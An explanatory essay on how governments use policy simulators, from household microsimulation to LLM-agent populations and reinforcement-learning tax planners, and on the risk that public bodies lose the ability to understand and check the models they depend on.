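# Algorithmic policy simulation and the risk of institutions losing their grasp on social and economic systems

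## What is policy simulation, and why might it weaken institutions?

A policy simulator is a computer model that estimates the effects of a policy before a government adopts it. Governments use simulators to estimate the cost of tax and benefit changes, plan roads and compare responses to an epidemic. Some simulators apply a policy's rules to household records one by one. Others simulate interactions among thousands of artificial people, and in the newest of these, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) generates the people's decisions. Simulation can help a government find some mistakes before they do harm. But a government that relies on a simulator depends on software for part of its reasoning, and its own staff may not be able to follow that reasoning.

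### A benefit change, costed twice

A hypothetical welfare ministry pays low earners up to £600 a month and withdraws 60p of that for every pound a household earns. Ministers would like to withdraw only 50p, so that work pays better, and they want to know what the change will cost.

Without a simulator, an official might find that current claimants earn an average of £700 a month and reason that each will keep an extra 10p in the pound, or £70. For 200,000 claimants, that makes £14 million a month. With a simulator, the ministry applies the old and new rules to individual household records. Suppose it has three records, each representing 100,000 similar households.

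| Monthly earnings | Benefit at 60p | Benefit at 50p | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £300 | £350 | £50 |
| £900 | £60 | £150 | £90 |
| £1,100 | £0 | £50 | £50 |

The gains add up to £190, which makes £19 million a month. The £5 million that the official missed goes to the households on £1,100. They earned too much to claim under the old rule, so an average of current claimants leaves them out.

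Both figures assume that everyone keeps working the same hours. To drop that assumption, modellers need to know how strongly people respond to the new rule, which they can't read directly from the household records. They usually estimate it by calibration, which means adjusting a model's settings until its output matches known data, such as last year's benefit spending. But different settings can match the same data. A caseload of 800,000 fits a country where a million households qualify and 80% of them claim, and also one where 1.6 million qualify and half of them claim. If a reform makes another 200,000 households eligible, the first version predicts 160,000 new claims and the second predicts 100,000. Modellers therefore also need validation, which means testing a model against outcomes that nobody used to build it, such as the results of an earlier reform.

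Two years after the change, the ministry will know what it spent, but however good the model is, it will never know what it would have spent had it left the 60p rule alone. That missing figure is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different policy, which no one can observe directly. Any claim about what a policy achieved compares a recorded outcome with a counterfactual, and simulators exist largely to estimate the counterfactual.

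Ten years later, a contractor maintains the simulator, the response settings come from a dataset that the ministry cannot inspect, and no official can explain why the answer is £19 million rather than £14 million. The ministry still has the better figure, but it has lost some of its institutional grasp, meaning a public body's ability to understand, check and change what drives the system it is responsible for. Anyone can find the source of the £5 million difference in a table of three records, but finding it among millions of records and a few hundred settings requires someone who has kept the skill to do so.

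### Predicting, steering and understanding

Discussions of "controlling" an economy through data often conflate three abilities: predicting what a system will do, steering it towards a target, and understanding why it behaves as it does, well enough to say what would follow if some part of it changed. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others. Weather forecasters can predict a storm but cannot move it, and seismologists understand a good deal about why faults slip but cannot give the date of the next earthquake.

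Institutions also commonly steer systems they don't understand, often without harm. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly gives an example in his book *WTF?* (2017). Colombia had a chronic problem with dropped telephone calls, which the government tackled with fines and investigations that lasted three years. The minister, Diego Molano Vega, replaced these with a rule that phone companies had to refund customers for every dropped call. By his account, the problem was gone after a year and $33 million in refunds. The ministry didn't need to know why calls dropped or forecast how many would, because the rule put the cost on companies that could find out.

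The scheme runs into trouble when conditions change. For example, a phone company could reduce its refunds for dropped calls by refusing to connect weak calls. A ministry that tracked only the number of dropped calls would record this as a success. Its staff would need some understanding of how a phone network works to notice the problem, but the scheme's main appeal was that it didn't require that understanding.

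### The worry as Battaglia, Mei and Dumas put it

Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018) apply this kind of concern to policy simulation in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence*, a wide-ranging position paper that compares societies to nervous systems and has only a few sentences on simulation. They write that predictive frameworks built on large data sets are widening what people can decide and do, "with some threats". They ask how institutions can use the growing mass of data without losing their grasp on "the algorithmic grounding of our own socioeconomic system".

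The paper supports that remark with two other arguments. The first is that institutions can judge a rule only after watching it work for a while, and meanwhile people keep behaving in ways that no rule-maker foresaw. Battaglia and colleagues therefore think a "governance deficit" may be unavoidable. Simulation is tempting to institutions because it seems to let them judge a rule without the wait. The second argument is that if a public or private group owns the system that forecasts what policies will do, narrow assumptions in the system can lend legitimacy to actions that do not represent the people affected. Battaglia and colleagues propose making the methods accessible to, and usable by, everyone with a stake in the decision.

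This is thin evidence, because the paper describes no institution that lost its grasp and no mechanism by which one would. The phrase "algorithmic grounding" of an economy is also ambiguous. It could mean the software that already runs inside the economy, in trading, lending and web search, or the software that a government uses to make its own decisions. A public body might lose track of either. The three writers Battaglia and colleagues cite here worry about different halves of the problem, which partly explains their heated disagreement. O'Reilly wants governments to run more software so that they can keep up with the software in the market. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, fears what that would do to politics. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale is mainly concerned with the code inside private firms.

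### O'Reilly's proposal

The phrase "algorithmic regulation" apparently dates from a September 2011 post by O'Reilly, which Tim McCormick reproduces. The US government had given states $7.6 billion to help homeowners escape foreclosure. Eighteen months later, about 7,500 homeowners had received money, while banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. O'Reilly argued that the government had built a bureaucracy to manage a process, when it should have set a target for the number of mortgages relieved, let the banks choose the method, and tested the result.

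O'Reilly developed this idea in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* (2013), a chapter of the collection *Beyond Transparency*. The chapter begins with examples of how a car's electronics regulate its fuel mixture, an autopilot regulates a plane, and card companies regulate charges to catch fraud. In each case, someone understands the outcome they want, instruments measure in real time whether it is happening, and an algorithm makes adjustments as new data arrive. The algorithm itself is also periodically checked in more depth to see whether it is right.

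Most law, on O'Reilly's account, fixes procedures instead, and they stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Gordon Bruce, once chief information officer of Honolulu, tried to change something and was told that it was against the law. When Bruce asked to see the law, it turned out to be a regulation, and then a policy that "Mr. Somebody" had put in place twenty years before. O'Reilly concludes that legislatures should write only goals, rights and limits into law, and that agencies should treat the detailed regulations underneath as programmers treat code, constantly revising them based on measured results.

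Central banks are O'Reilly's strongest case. Their aims are clear, public data show whether they meet them, and they adjust policy when they miss. People who want looser or tighter money mostly accept the arrangement anyway. But committees of people set interest rates, using models for guidance, and they have to explain their decisions afterwards. Central banking therefore supports the case for public targets and regular measurement, but it is weak evidence for letting software make the adjustments.

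The better argument for automation is speed. Financial firms trade by algorithm, faster than any official can react. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, the US Securities and Exchange Commission built models that flag hedge funds with suspiciously good returns, but each flag still leads to a long investigation of a single case. By contrast, when Google finds a new kind of spam, it changes the ranking rule for everyone.

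O'Reilly acknowledges some of the risks of algorithmic regulation, including that it gives regulators more power, that agencies will find new uses for data they collected for another purpose, and that the harm to privacy could be large. As safeguards, he proposes strict limits on reusing data, data that outsiders can audit, and checks against the original goal as well as the current rules.

The proposal depends above all on agreement about outcomes. McCormick raised this with O'Reilly on Twitter in February 2014, using the planning theorists' term "wicked problem" for a question on which people's values conflict. McCormick asked what the defined goal would be for housing policy in San Francisco. O'Reilly had already replied that failing to solve every problem is no reason to ignore techniques that work better for others. That is fair, but it considerably narrows the proposal's scope, because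 most of what legislatures fight about is more like San Francisco housing than like dropped calls.

### Morozov and Pasquale

Morozov's objection is more fundamental than the difficulty of choosing targets. *The Real Privacy Problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2013), which attacks O'Reilly's phrase by name, argues that once citizens supply data in real time, officials can replace coalition-building, bargaining and deliberation with administration by data. In this account, officials no longer have to justify a policy to anyone, because they know enough about each person to nudge them by appealing to self-interest. As decisions become automatic, fewer people can explain how the system makes them.

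For that last step Morozov relies on two legal scholars. Spiros Simitis, then data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, warned in 1985 that automation would give citizens a less clear picture of their institutions. Tal Zarsky later described data-mining systems that weigh thousands of variables. If asked why such a system had singled someone out, a government could say little more than that the algorithm had based its finding on previous cases. The result, according to Morozov, is that "everything seems to work" and nobody knows exactly why.

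In a 2014 *Guardian* essay that Battaglia and colleagues cite, Morozov added that the way politics is done shapes its goals. If that is right, a legislature cannot set the outcomes first and hand over the methods, as O'Reilly proposes, because people often discover what they want, and what they will put up with, by arguing about methods. Morozov writes that societies should at times tolerate more risk and inefficiency for the sake of democracy.

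O'Reilly's Honolulu story is awkward for Morozov's argument. Long before anyone proposed algorithmic regulation, a city government was following a rule whose origin its staff had misremembered, so algorithmic regulation should be compared with bureaucracy as it exists. Still, Bruce found out where the rule came from by asking a few questions, and could then change it. With a system of the kind Zarsky describes, there may be no person to trace a rule back to.

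*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) argues that powerful companies abuse secrecy for profit. Hidden algorithms can make or ruin reputations and even devastate an economy, yet people long assumed that the decisions behind them were neutral and technical. Legal and practical secrecy makes reckless conduct easy to hide in code, and underfunded regulators may have uncovered only a small part of it. Pasquale considers disclosure only a first step and argues that the largest firms' important decisions should also be fair and open to criticism.

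O'Reilly shares some of this concern, and has complained in an interview with McKinsey of living in "a world of black boxes". They differ over how much secrecy to allow. O'Reilly defends some of it in the 2013 chapter, because spammers and fraudsters would exploit a published algorithm. In his view, users are protected because they can judge Google's results for themselves and switch to a rival. This argument does not carry over to government, because a claimant who distrusts the benefit agency's model has no other agency to try.

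### The proposal as a control system

Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, analyse O'Reilly's idea in engineering terms and recognise its features as those of a feedback controller, such as a thermostat. A controller measures the state of a system (*y*), compares it with a target (*r*) and acts on the difference (*r − y*). A thermostat acts by adjusting the heat, while a controller for a society would act through incentives, such as a discount, a fine or a change in somebody's score, and rely on people to adjust their behaviour in their own interest.

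A controller of this kind needs a clear target, an accurate reading of the present state, and a way to predict, at least in probabilities, what its actions will do. The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that any central body could obtain such a reading for an economy. O'Reilly's list does not mention prediction, which policy simulators are meant to supply. Feedback corrects a policy only after it has gone wrong. That is fine for parking charges, but a mistake in a pension reform may take thirty years to show up in the measurements.

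Cristianini and Scantamburlo see a weak point in the measurement. Nobody can measure the quality of a university directly, so rankings combine proxies such as the number of highly cited researchers. Universities responded by hiring "ranking managers" and bending internal rules to raise their scores. As people adapt, the proxy can become a worse measure of the goal, while the controller still acts only on *r − y*. Ride-hailing has a similar problem. O'Reilly wrote in 2013 that in peer-to-peer car services reputation had replaced regulation, "seemingly with no ill effect". Six years later, Cristianini and Scantamburlo cited reports that Uber might deactivate drivers who fell below 4.6 stars out of 5 on some services, and that some drivers put up with bad behaviour from passengers for fear of a retaliatory review, a harm that passengers' star ratings don't measure.

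Whoever writes the formula that turns records into scores can steer everyone in the database, even though the system looks decentralised because millions of people make their own choices in it. Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe this as a transfer of power from current institutions to new ones that may be hard to reverse, and they want public debate to come before deployment. They call the mechanism that makes it hard to reverse "gravitational pull". Each person who joins makes it harder for others to stay out, until nobody can realistically leave alone, even if many would prefer to. Their example is the ORCID number, which began as a way to tell apart researchers with the same name. Many journals now require one, and it would take only a few more steps for it to carry a compulsory score.

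Most of this is reasoning about a system that nobody had built. In 2019 the two authors called algorithmic regulation little more than "a tempting idea". Even China's national social credit scheme did not meet their definition, because it relied on blacklists and no algorithm generated its penalties. Their evidence comes from rankings, credit scores and commercial platforms, which people can usually leave, though they lose something by doing so.

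The last part of O'Reilly's design, the periodic check on whether the algorithm is right, matters most for institutional grasp. Someone has to be able to carry out that check and have the authority to act on the findings. Cristianini and Scantamburlo ask, but do not answer, who would be in charge of changing the value function, the formula that defines the whole system's goals.

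## How does a simulator turn data into a policy forecast?

A simulator combines records of how things are with assumptions about how people will respond to a policy change. The assumptions often matter more than the records, so anyone checking a forecast needs to know where they enter the simulation. This differs between the five main methods: microsimulation, counterfactuals learned from administrative records, macroeconomic models, agent-based models and populations of LLM agents.

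### Microsimulation

Microsimulation applies a policy's rules to each record in a sample of real or synthetic households and adds up the results, as the welfare ministry did with its three records. A real ministry uses thousands of records from a survey or a tax register. Because the program handles each household separately, it can also show who gains and who loses by income, region or family type. The American economist Guy Orcutt proposed the approach in 1957, when most economic models worked with national totals and could not show which households a policy would affect.

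The forecast is all arithmetic as long as nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a household earns £120,000 and pays 40% tax on everything above £50,000, which comes to £28,000. If the rate rises to 45% and the household earns the same, it pays £31,500, and the government gains £3,500.

But the household now keeps 55p of each extra pound instead of 60p. Its members might work less, retire earlier or take their income in a form that is taxed less. Economists summarise these responses in one number, the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage change in reported income when the share of each extra pound that people keep changes by 1%. Here that share has fallen by 8.3%. With an elasticity of 0.4, income falls by 0.4 × 8.3%, or 3.3%, to about £116,000. The household then pays 45% of £66,000, and the government gains only £1,700.

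| Elasticity | Household's income | Tax paid at 45% | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £120,000 | £31,500 | £3,500 |
| 0.2 | £118,000 | £30,600 | £2,600 |
| 0.4 | £116,000 | £29,700 | £1,700 |
| 0.8 | £112,000 | £27,900 | −£100 |

The modeller halves the answer by choosing 0.4 instead of zero, and at 0.8 the tax rise loses money, even though the household's record is the same in every row. A minister who sees two forecasts of the national total cannot tell whether they differ because of the data or because of this one setting.

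Using a single elasticity for everyone can also produce a wrong forecast of who pays. A nurse on a fixed rota has little control over her taxable income, while the owner of a company can often decide when to pay herself. If the modeller assigns both an elasticity of 0.4, the total may be right even though the forecast for each of them is wrong.

### Learning responses from administrative records

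Ideally, the elasticity comes from what people did when an earlier policy changed. Governments hold plenty of evidence of this in administrative records such as tax returns, benefit claims and school results, which can cover a whole population. But each record shows what happened to a person under only one policy, so the analyst has to estimate what would have happened under another.

Suppose an employment agency wants to know whether its training course gets people into work. Within a year, 60% of those who took the course have a job, compared with 39% of those who didn't. The course doesn't explain all of this 21-point difference, because 80% of the people who took it had recently lost their jobs, compared with 30% of the others, and people who have just lost a job find work more easily anyway.

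| | Found work after the course | Found work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recently unemployed | 66% | 60% |
| Long-term unemployed | 36% | 30% |

Within each group, the course adds only 6 points. The other 15 come from the mix of people who signed up.

Machine learning extends this comparison to hundreds of characteristics. The analyst trains a model to predict whether a person finds work, given everything in their record and whether they took the course. The analyst then runs the model twice for each person, once as if they took the course and once as if they didn't. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect on that person. Averaging the differences gives a forecast for the whole policy, or for any group the agency might offer the course to.

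The forecast is reliable only if the records contain everything that affects both who takes the course and who finds work. If motivated people sign up and the register has no field for motivation, the model will count the effect of their motivation as an effect of the course. Adding more records doesn't help, because they lack that field too. The records must also include comparable people who did and didn't take the course. If nobody over 60 has taken it, any prediction for that age group is an extrapolation. Governments often want to forecast the effects of policies that no one has tried, which requires the same kind of extrapolation.

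A model can also predict behaviour well without predicting how behaviour will change. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained only to match people's recorded decisions may fail when their circumstances shift. They trained a neural network on households observed at two dates and penalised it for errors in both the level and the change between dates. The simulated distribution of household consumption overlapped the real one by 94.9%. Individual adjustments, which a tax forecast needs most, were harder to predict, especially changes in hours worked.

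### Macroeconomic models

A basic microsimulation holds wages, prices and interest rates fixed. That is reasonable for a small change to a benefit, but if a tax reform leads millions of people to work less, employers may have to raise wages. Macroeconomic models are meant to capture such effects by tracking economy-wide totals over time.

Macroeconomic simulators mainly use national accounts and similar statistics. In the 1950s, modellers used these to estimate equations for how totals such as consumer spending and income had moved together in the past. Such equations forecast a new policy's effects well only if people respond to it as they did to the old one, an assumption that the economist Robert Lucas attacked in 1976. Many later models instead derive the behaviour of households and firms from what they want.

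Mi and colleagues use a model of this later kind for the part of their simulator that moves the economy from one year to the next. In its simplest version, households choose how much to work and spend so as to get the most satisfaction over time from what they consume, less the burden of working. One representative firm stands in for all producers and makes output *Y* from capital *K* and labour *L*:

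*Y = Z × K^α × L^(1−α)*

Here *Z* is productivity, and *α* sets how much capital matters relative to labour. The government must pay for its purchases and repay its old debt, with interest, from taxes and new borrowing. Output that households and the government don't use becomes investment. Next year's capital is that investment plus the old capital that hasn't worn out.

Suppose that *α* is 0.3 and a tax rise leads people to work 1% fewer hours. Output then falls by about 0.7% in the first year. If households also save less, investment drops, so firms have less capital in the second year and output falls further. The program repeats this calculation for as many years as the ministry wants, then runs it again without the tax rise. The policy forecast is the difference between the two paths.

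The crucial assumption is that people's preferences stay the same when policy changes. Modellers calibrate settings for how patient households are and how readily they work more when pay rises, then hold those settings fixed while they change the policy. Models that average all firms into one and all households into one also can't show a firm going bankrupt while its competitor grows, or a gap between rich and poor households. Newer models include households with different levels of wealth, but each extra kind of difference makes the equations harder to solve.

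### Agent-based models

The effects of some policies depend on who meets whom. Closing a school during an epidemic, for instance, affects the children's grandparents and the grandparents' neighbours. An agent-based model simulates many separate actors who follow behavioural rules and interact. The program adds up the results of their interactions to get totals, so nobody has to solve equations for the whole economy.

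Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, set out the general procedure. Every agent has a state, which might include age, job and whether the person has an infection. At each step the program updates that state from the agent's contacts, the surrounding conditions and a few settings shared by all agents. It then updates the surroundings and starts again. In their model of COVID-19 in New York City, a person's chance of catching the virus in one step is

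*p = 1 − exp(−β × S × I / n)*

where *n* is the number of contacts, *I* the number of those who are infectious, *S* the person's susceptibility and *β* how easily the virus spreads. Take *β* as 3, which is within the range that Chopra and colleagues use for the Delta variant, and *S* as 1. A person with ten contacts, two of them infectious, has a 45% chance of infection. If one of those two stays at home, the chance falls to 26%. A sick-pay scheme would enter the model as a higher probability of staying at home, and the model would work out how many infections that prevents further along the chain.

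Researchers calibrate settings such as *β* to real case numbers, but different explanations can fit the same data, as with the ministry's benefit caseload. Chopra and colleagues give the example of the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. A high value may mean the virus is very infectious or people are meeting a lot. The difference hardly matters for describing last month's wave, but a lockdown works by reducing meetings, so its forecast effect depends on which explanation is right.

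The forecast therefore depends on the behavioural rules, which researchers usually write by hand. The next step is to replace these rules with a language model. *SocioVerse2* (2026) examines what this changes by building two versions of each of several classic agent-based models, including Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation with 810 residents and a simulated flock of 40 birds. In one version the agents follow the original rule, and in the other a chain of prompts to a language model decides what they do. Agents in both versions have the same information and the same possible actions, so any difference in the outcome must come from how they decide. The original version is much easier to check, because an official can read the rule "move if fewer than a third of your neighbours are like you" and disagree with it, while a language model contains no such rule to read.

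### Populations of LLM agents

An LLM agent is a simulated person or organisation that uses a large language model to make its choices. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that runs more than 10,000 of these agents, each averaging 500 interactions a day.

Every agent begins with a profile, a text description of its name, age, gender, education and personality. The simulator also tracks things that change, such as the agent's finances, its mood and the strength of its relationships on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent's memory is a diary in two parts. One records events with their times and places, and the other records what the agent supposedly thought about them.

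When the agent has to act, the software puts the relevant parts of all this into a prompt, including ratings from 0 to 10 for six emotions and a list of unmet needs, from food and rest to self-fulfilment. The language model then returns a plan, such as meeting a friend at a café.

Ordinary code carries out many of the remaining steps. The simulator chooses the café with a "gravity" formula, in which the probability of choosing a place rises with its attractiveness and falls with distance. If the formula squares the distance, an agent choosing between two equally attractive cafés, one 1 km away and the other 2 km, goes to the nearer one 80% of the time. Other code moves the agent through a street map, then adds the outcome to the diary for use in later prompts. Piao and colleagues keep such calculations away from the language model because it can get them wrong.

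Economic decisions follow the same pattern. The agent decides how willing it is to work and to spend, and the simulator converts this into working hours, a monthly income and a monthly budget. Simulated firms turn the labour into goods and adjust wages and prices. A simulated government collects income tax, a bank pays interest, and a statistics office calculates GDP, average hours and consumption per person. To test a policy, a researcher changes the tax rate or adds a monthly payment, runs the simulation again and compares the statistics.

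Piao and colleagues used this set-up to study a universal basic income, among other things. They acknowledge that its economy has no unemployment or wage bargaining. The simulation can therefore show how a basic income changes the hours people choose to work, but not whether they would lose a job or hold out for a better one, which is a large part of the debate about basic income.

Even with a complete economy, the method would assume that a language model, given a description of a person, produces what that person would do. There are reasons to doubt this. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, review evidence that language models drift towards an "average persona", making less varied choices than real people and expressing opinions that lean towards those of wealthy, young and liberal groups. They also worry that safety training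 makes simulated people too agreeable, so that a researcher looking for conflict won't find it. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) summarises survey research that raises similar doubts. Artificial respondents can match the average answer, but they differ too little from one another, and their answers shift when the prompt is reworded.

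Too little variation among simulated households is a serious defect in a policy simulator, because the average household is rarely the one in trouble. If a heating subsidy ends, the ministry needs to know how many families will fall behind on their bills. A simulated population with the right average income and caution could still contain far too few such families.

### Simulating 8.4 million people with 400 queries

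Asking a language model about every resident of a city, every week, costs too much. In AgentTorch, their open-source simulation software, Chopra and colleagues avoid this by grouping residents into a much smaller number of types, which they call archetypes. If the prompt mentions only age group and sex, all women in their thirties produce the same prompt, so there is no point in sending it half a million times.

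The software sorts residents into archetypes and sends the prompt for each archetype several times. It uses the share of "yes" answers as the probability when it randomly draws each resident's decision. If two thirds of the answers for an archetype are "yes, I will go to work", each resident of that archetype has a two-thirds chance of working that week. The number of prompts depends on the number of archetypes and kinds of decision, and hardly at all on the size of the city. Chopra and colleagues needed only 400 queries to generate one weekly decision for each of 8.4 million simulated New Yorkers.

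The full prompt gives the person's age, gender, district and income, the number of new local infections, how long the pandemic has lasted and any stimulus payment that month. The language model must then say whether the person will isolate and whether they will work, and answers such as "it is unclear" are not allowed. In the 400-query run, the software queried the language model three times per archetype, so the estimated probability could only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. Simulated people of the same archetype do make different choices, but only by chance. The simulation can't represent someone who stays at home because her mother has cancer unless the prompt mentions mothers.

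With a budget of 300 queries per step, archetypes still gave the best forecasts of infections and unemployment among the methods Chopra and colleagues tried. Hand-written rules for all 8.4 million residents came next, and 300 individually prompted agents, scaled up to represent the city, did worst. A virus spreads through a network of contacts, and 300 people are a poor substitute for a city's network. However, Chopra and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out that the language model's training text included accounts of the months it was simulating.

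### Why scale is not validity

*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a "500-million-persona resource", the largest figure in this field so far. Each persona is a synthetic household record with 36 fields, built from survey data. The main experiment used 12 million of these records.

In that experiment, a small language model called YN-mini made two choices for each household. It first chose whether to put off a purchase of 20,000 yuan, borrow half the money, or borrow all of it. It then made the same choice with the price and the credit limit both at 30,000 yuan. A separate program calculated each household's cash and debt for the following year. The run took just under four hours on 14 graphics processors and produced 288 million monthly balances. The households never affected one another, so one person's borrowing didn't raise the interest rate for anybody else. This makes the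 experiment closer to a microsimulation with learned behaviour than to a simulated society.

On average, the higher price and limit raised a household's spending by 2,887 yuan over the year, and the share of households that defaulted rose by 1.7 percentage points. With 12 million households, the random error in those averages is tiny, about 35 times smaller than with 10,000, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of households. But every household's decision comes from the same model, so simulating more households does not reduce errors in how the model represents people's behavior.

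Li and colleagues report several signs of this. The model put off the purchase for every one of the 2.4 million households whose decision-maker was 65 or older, at both prices. In a smaller version of the experiment, built from 207 survey records, they gave the model the same financial facts in English and in Chinese. Raising the price and the credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan in English and by 1,194 yuan in Chinese. Simulating more households would not show which figure is closer to the truth, if either is. On survey questions that the model had not seen in training, it matched people's real answers 74.6% of the time, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 71.8%.

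In another test, which is more worrying for policy work, Li and colleagues used several models to predict the annual spending of 1,060 real households from the time of China's 2018 income tax cut. A larger model, YN-master-9B, had the smallest average error, although its predictions were 19.7% too low overall. They then ran this model with and without the tax cut. In the simulation, the cut gave households an average of 221 yuan over the last months of the year, and they spent 904 yuan less as a result. People might save a tax cut, but it is hard to see why they would save five times as much as they received. So the model that predicted spending best gave an implausible estimate of the policy's effect on spending, which is what a policy simulator is meant to estimate.

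Large simulations may also tempt governments to collect less data. *New Paper at AAMAS 2025* (Chopra, 2025), a post about the New York model, suggests that simulations costing a few hundred dollars could recreate census-level insights and help governments "move beyond traditional once-in-a-decade census taking". But the New York model gets its population from a census survey, and the researchers checked its behaviour against official labour statistics. A government that cut back its surveys because it had a simulator would lose the data the simulator needs and the means of detecting its errors.

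### From testing policies to choosing them

A ministry that simulates three tax rates still chooses the rates and decides what to do with the results. Software can take over part of that work too. *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026) describes Onelink-Community, a publicly available platform on which an official enters a policy idea and simulated residents respond to it. The system then writes a report, which the official can feed back in so that the software suggests a revised policy.

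Researchers had automated the whole search several years earlier. *The AI Economist* (2020) introduced a system in which one learner sets taxes while others adapt to them. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) gave a fuller account under the same title. Both papers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward.

Zheng and colleagues' main test was a small game world in which four or ten agents walk around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for coins. Some are better builders than others. An agent's reward rises with its coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with the work it does. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the program shares out the revenue equally. The planner is rewarded for increasing social welfare, which the researchers defined either as equality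 multiplied by productivity or as an average of the agents' utilities with extra weight for low earners.

Training two sides at once is unstable, because whenever the planner changes the taxes, the agents' best behaviour changes as well. Agents that pay heavy taxes before they have learned to earn a living may never learn at all. Zheng and colleagues therefore staged the training:

1. The agents learn to gather, trade and build while the cost of working rises gradually.
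2. The program introduces taxes, with highly random rates, so that the agents get used to many different schedules.
3. The planner begins to learn. It sets rates at the start of each simulated year, the agents act for 100 steps, and after ten years a new round begins. Both sides keep adjusting to each other.

The benchmark was a formula for the best tax rate that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, write it as

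*rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)*

where *G* is the weight that society gives to the welfare of people above a certain income, *a* describes how quickly incomes thin out at that level, and *e* is the elasticity from the tax example. With *G* at 0.4 and *a* at 2, an elasticity of 0.4 gives a rate of 43%. An elasticity of 0.87 gives 26%, and one of 3 gives just 9%.

In a simple economy that met the assumptions of the Saez tax formula, the AI planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the game world with four agents, the planner beat the Saez taxes by 8% on the weighted average of utilities and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the margins were 2% and 8.6%. The planner did better even though the agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. The comparison was fair to the Saez formula, because Zheng and colleagues used whichever elasticity made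 it perform best.

That elasticity was about 3, whereas a standard statistical estimate from the agents' incomes and taxes would have been about 0.87. Much of the gap came from trade. When the planner taxed the best builder more heavily, that agent bought less wood and stone, so the poorer agents who sold it earned less. The Saez formula assumes that people's responses don't affect one another. An analyst in the simulation who put the standard estimate into this formula would have set the wrong taxes.

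The AI planner's own tax schedules were strange, on average setting the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets either side. The simulated world had only a handful of agents, and the researchers had written its rules themselves. Yet Zheng and colleagues wrote that, given the complexity of these worlds, "it is not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of the schedules. A finance minister could hardly defend a tax in parliament without such an explanation.

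The ranking of tax schedules also depended on the objective. Under the weighted average of utilities, the Saez taxes always beat a stylised version of the US federal schedule, but under equality times productivity they often lost to it. Whoever writes the planner's reward therefore settles part of the political argument before the search begins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking holds only if people cannot respond in ways the simulation leaves out. The simulated agents could not emigrate, for instance. Zheng and colleagues said that their results were not ready for real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), called its work "a proof of concept".

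### Successors of 2025 and 2026

Later systems use language models as planners. Karten and colleagues simulated 100 workers, also language models, with personas drawn from US census data. The planner reads a summary of incomes, welfare and its best past attempts, then moves each tax rate by up to 20 points. Its taxes raised simulated welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule. The abstract also describes an improvement on Saez, but in this comparison a Saez-style search that adjusted rates step by step raised welfare by 114%.

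In this version, the researchers' measure of welfare depended partly on a language model's judgment of whether each simulated worker was satisfied with their taxes. The penalty for dissatisfaction was so large that a one-bracket mismatch halved a worker's utility. Part of the 93% gain may therefore reflect the model's judgments about satisfaction. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that another language-model planner outperformed three other tax systems, including Saez's, also in simulation.

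*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates several governments competing for capital, whereas the AI Economist simulated only one. A government that taxes capital more than the average loses some of it to the others, in proportion to the difference. With two governments, the paper's method reduced income inequality by 5.0% and raised average GDP by 4.1% compared with a standard learning algorithm playing the same game. These figures don't show how the method compares with existing tax systems.

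Mi and colleagues come closest to how a finance ministry might use such a tool. A language model proposes tax policies, tries them out in the simulated economy and then picks one. Compared with having the model choose without trying any policies first, this raised simulated GDP for 2025 by 10.29% in a scenario with an epidemic and by 8.89% in one without. This shows that the planner can find policies that do well in the simulation, but not that they would do well in the real economy. For some systems, nobody has begun to test whether simulated results hold in the real world. In *Neetyabhas*, Deshkar, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2026) trained policymakers for a simulated epidemic and tested them only on data that the simulation had generated.

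Searching for the best policy also makes a simulator's errors more dangerous. Suppose a ministry compares 100 policies that would all achieve nothing, using a simulator whose estimates are typically off by £1 billion in either direction. The top-ranked policy would appear to be worth about £2.5 billion, only because its estimate had the largest error in its favour. With three policies, the winner would appear to be worth about £0.85 billion. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as comparing billions of economic designs, and a search that wide will pick out policies whose benefits the simulator overestimates. One precaution is to test the winning policy in a second simulator that a different team has built from different data, since the two are less likely to share mistakes.

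## Where are governments using policy simulation now?

As of late 2026, governments mostly simulate taxes and benefits, using microsimulation models whose basic design is decades old. Public bodies barely use LLM agents. In the only well-documented case where LLM agents shaped a real plan, the plan was for evacuating a private university's stadium.

These uses differ in how much of the decision officials leave to the software. A simulator informs a decision if officials read its estimates and choose for themselves, and it recommends one if it also proposes or ranks options. It would make the decision if its output took effect without anyone's approval, but none of these systems works that way.

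| Institution | Simulator | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Treasury | Its own household models | Informs | Routine |
| UK Treasury | PolicyEngine | Informs | Pilot, not in use as of December 2024 |
| 10 Downing Street | Adapted PolicyEngine | Informs | Six-month fellowship |
| European Commission | EUROMOD | Informs | Routine |
| A private US university | 13,000 LLM agents | Informs | Two changes to procedures in 2025 |
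| Japanese local authorities | Hitachi and Kyoto University's scenario tool | Recommends | Planning exercises |
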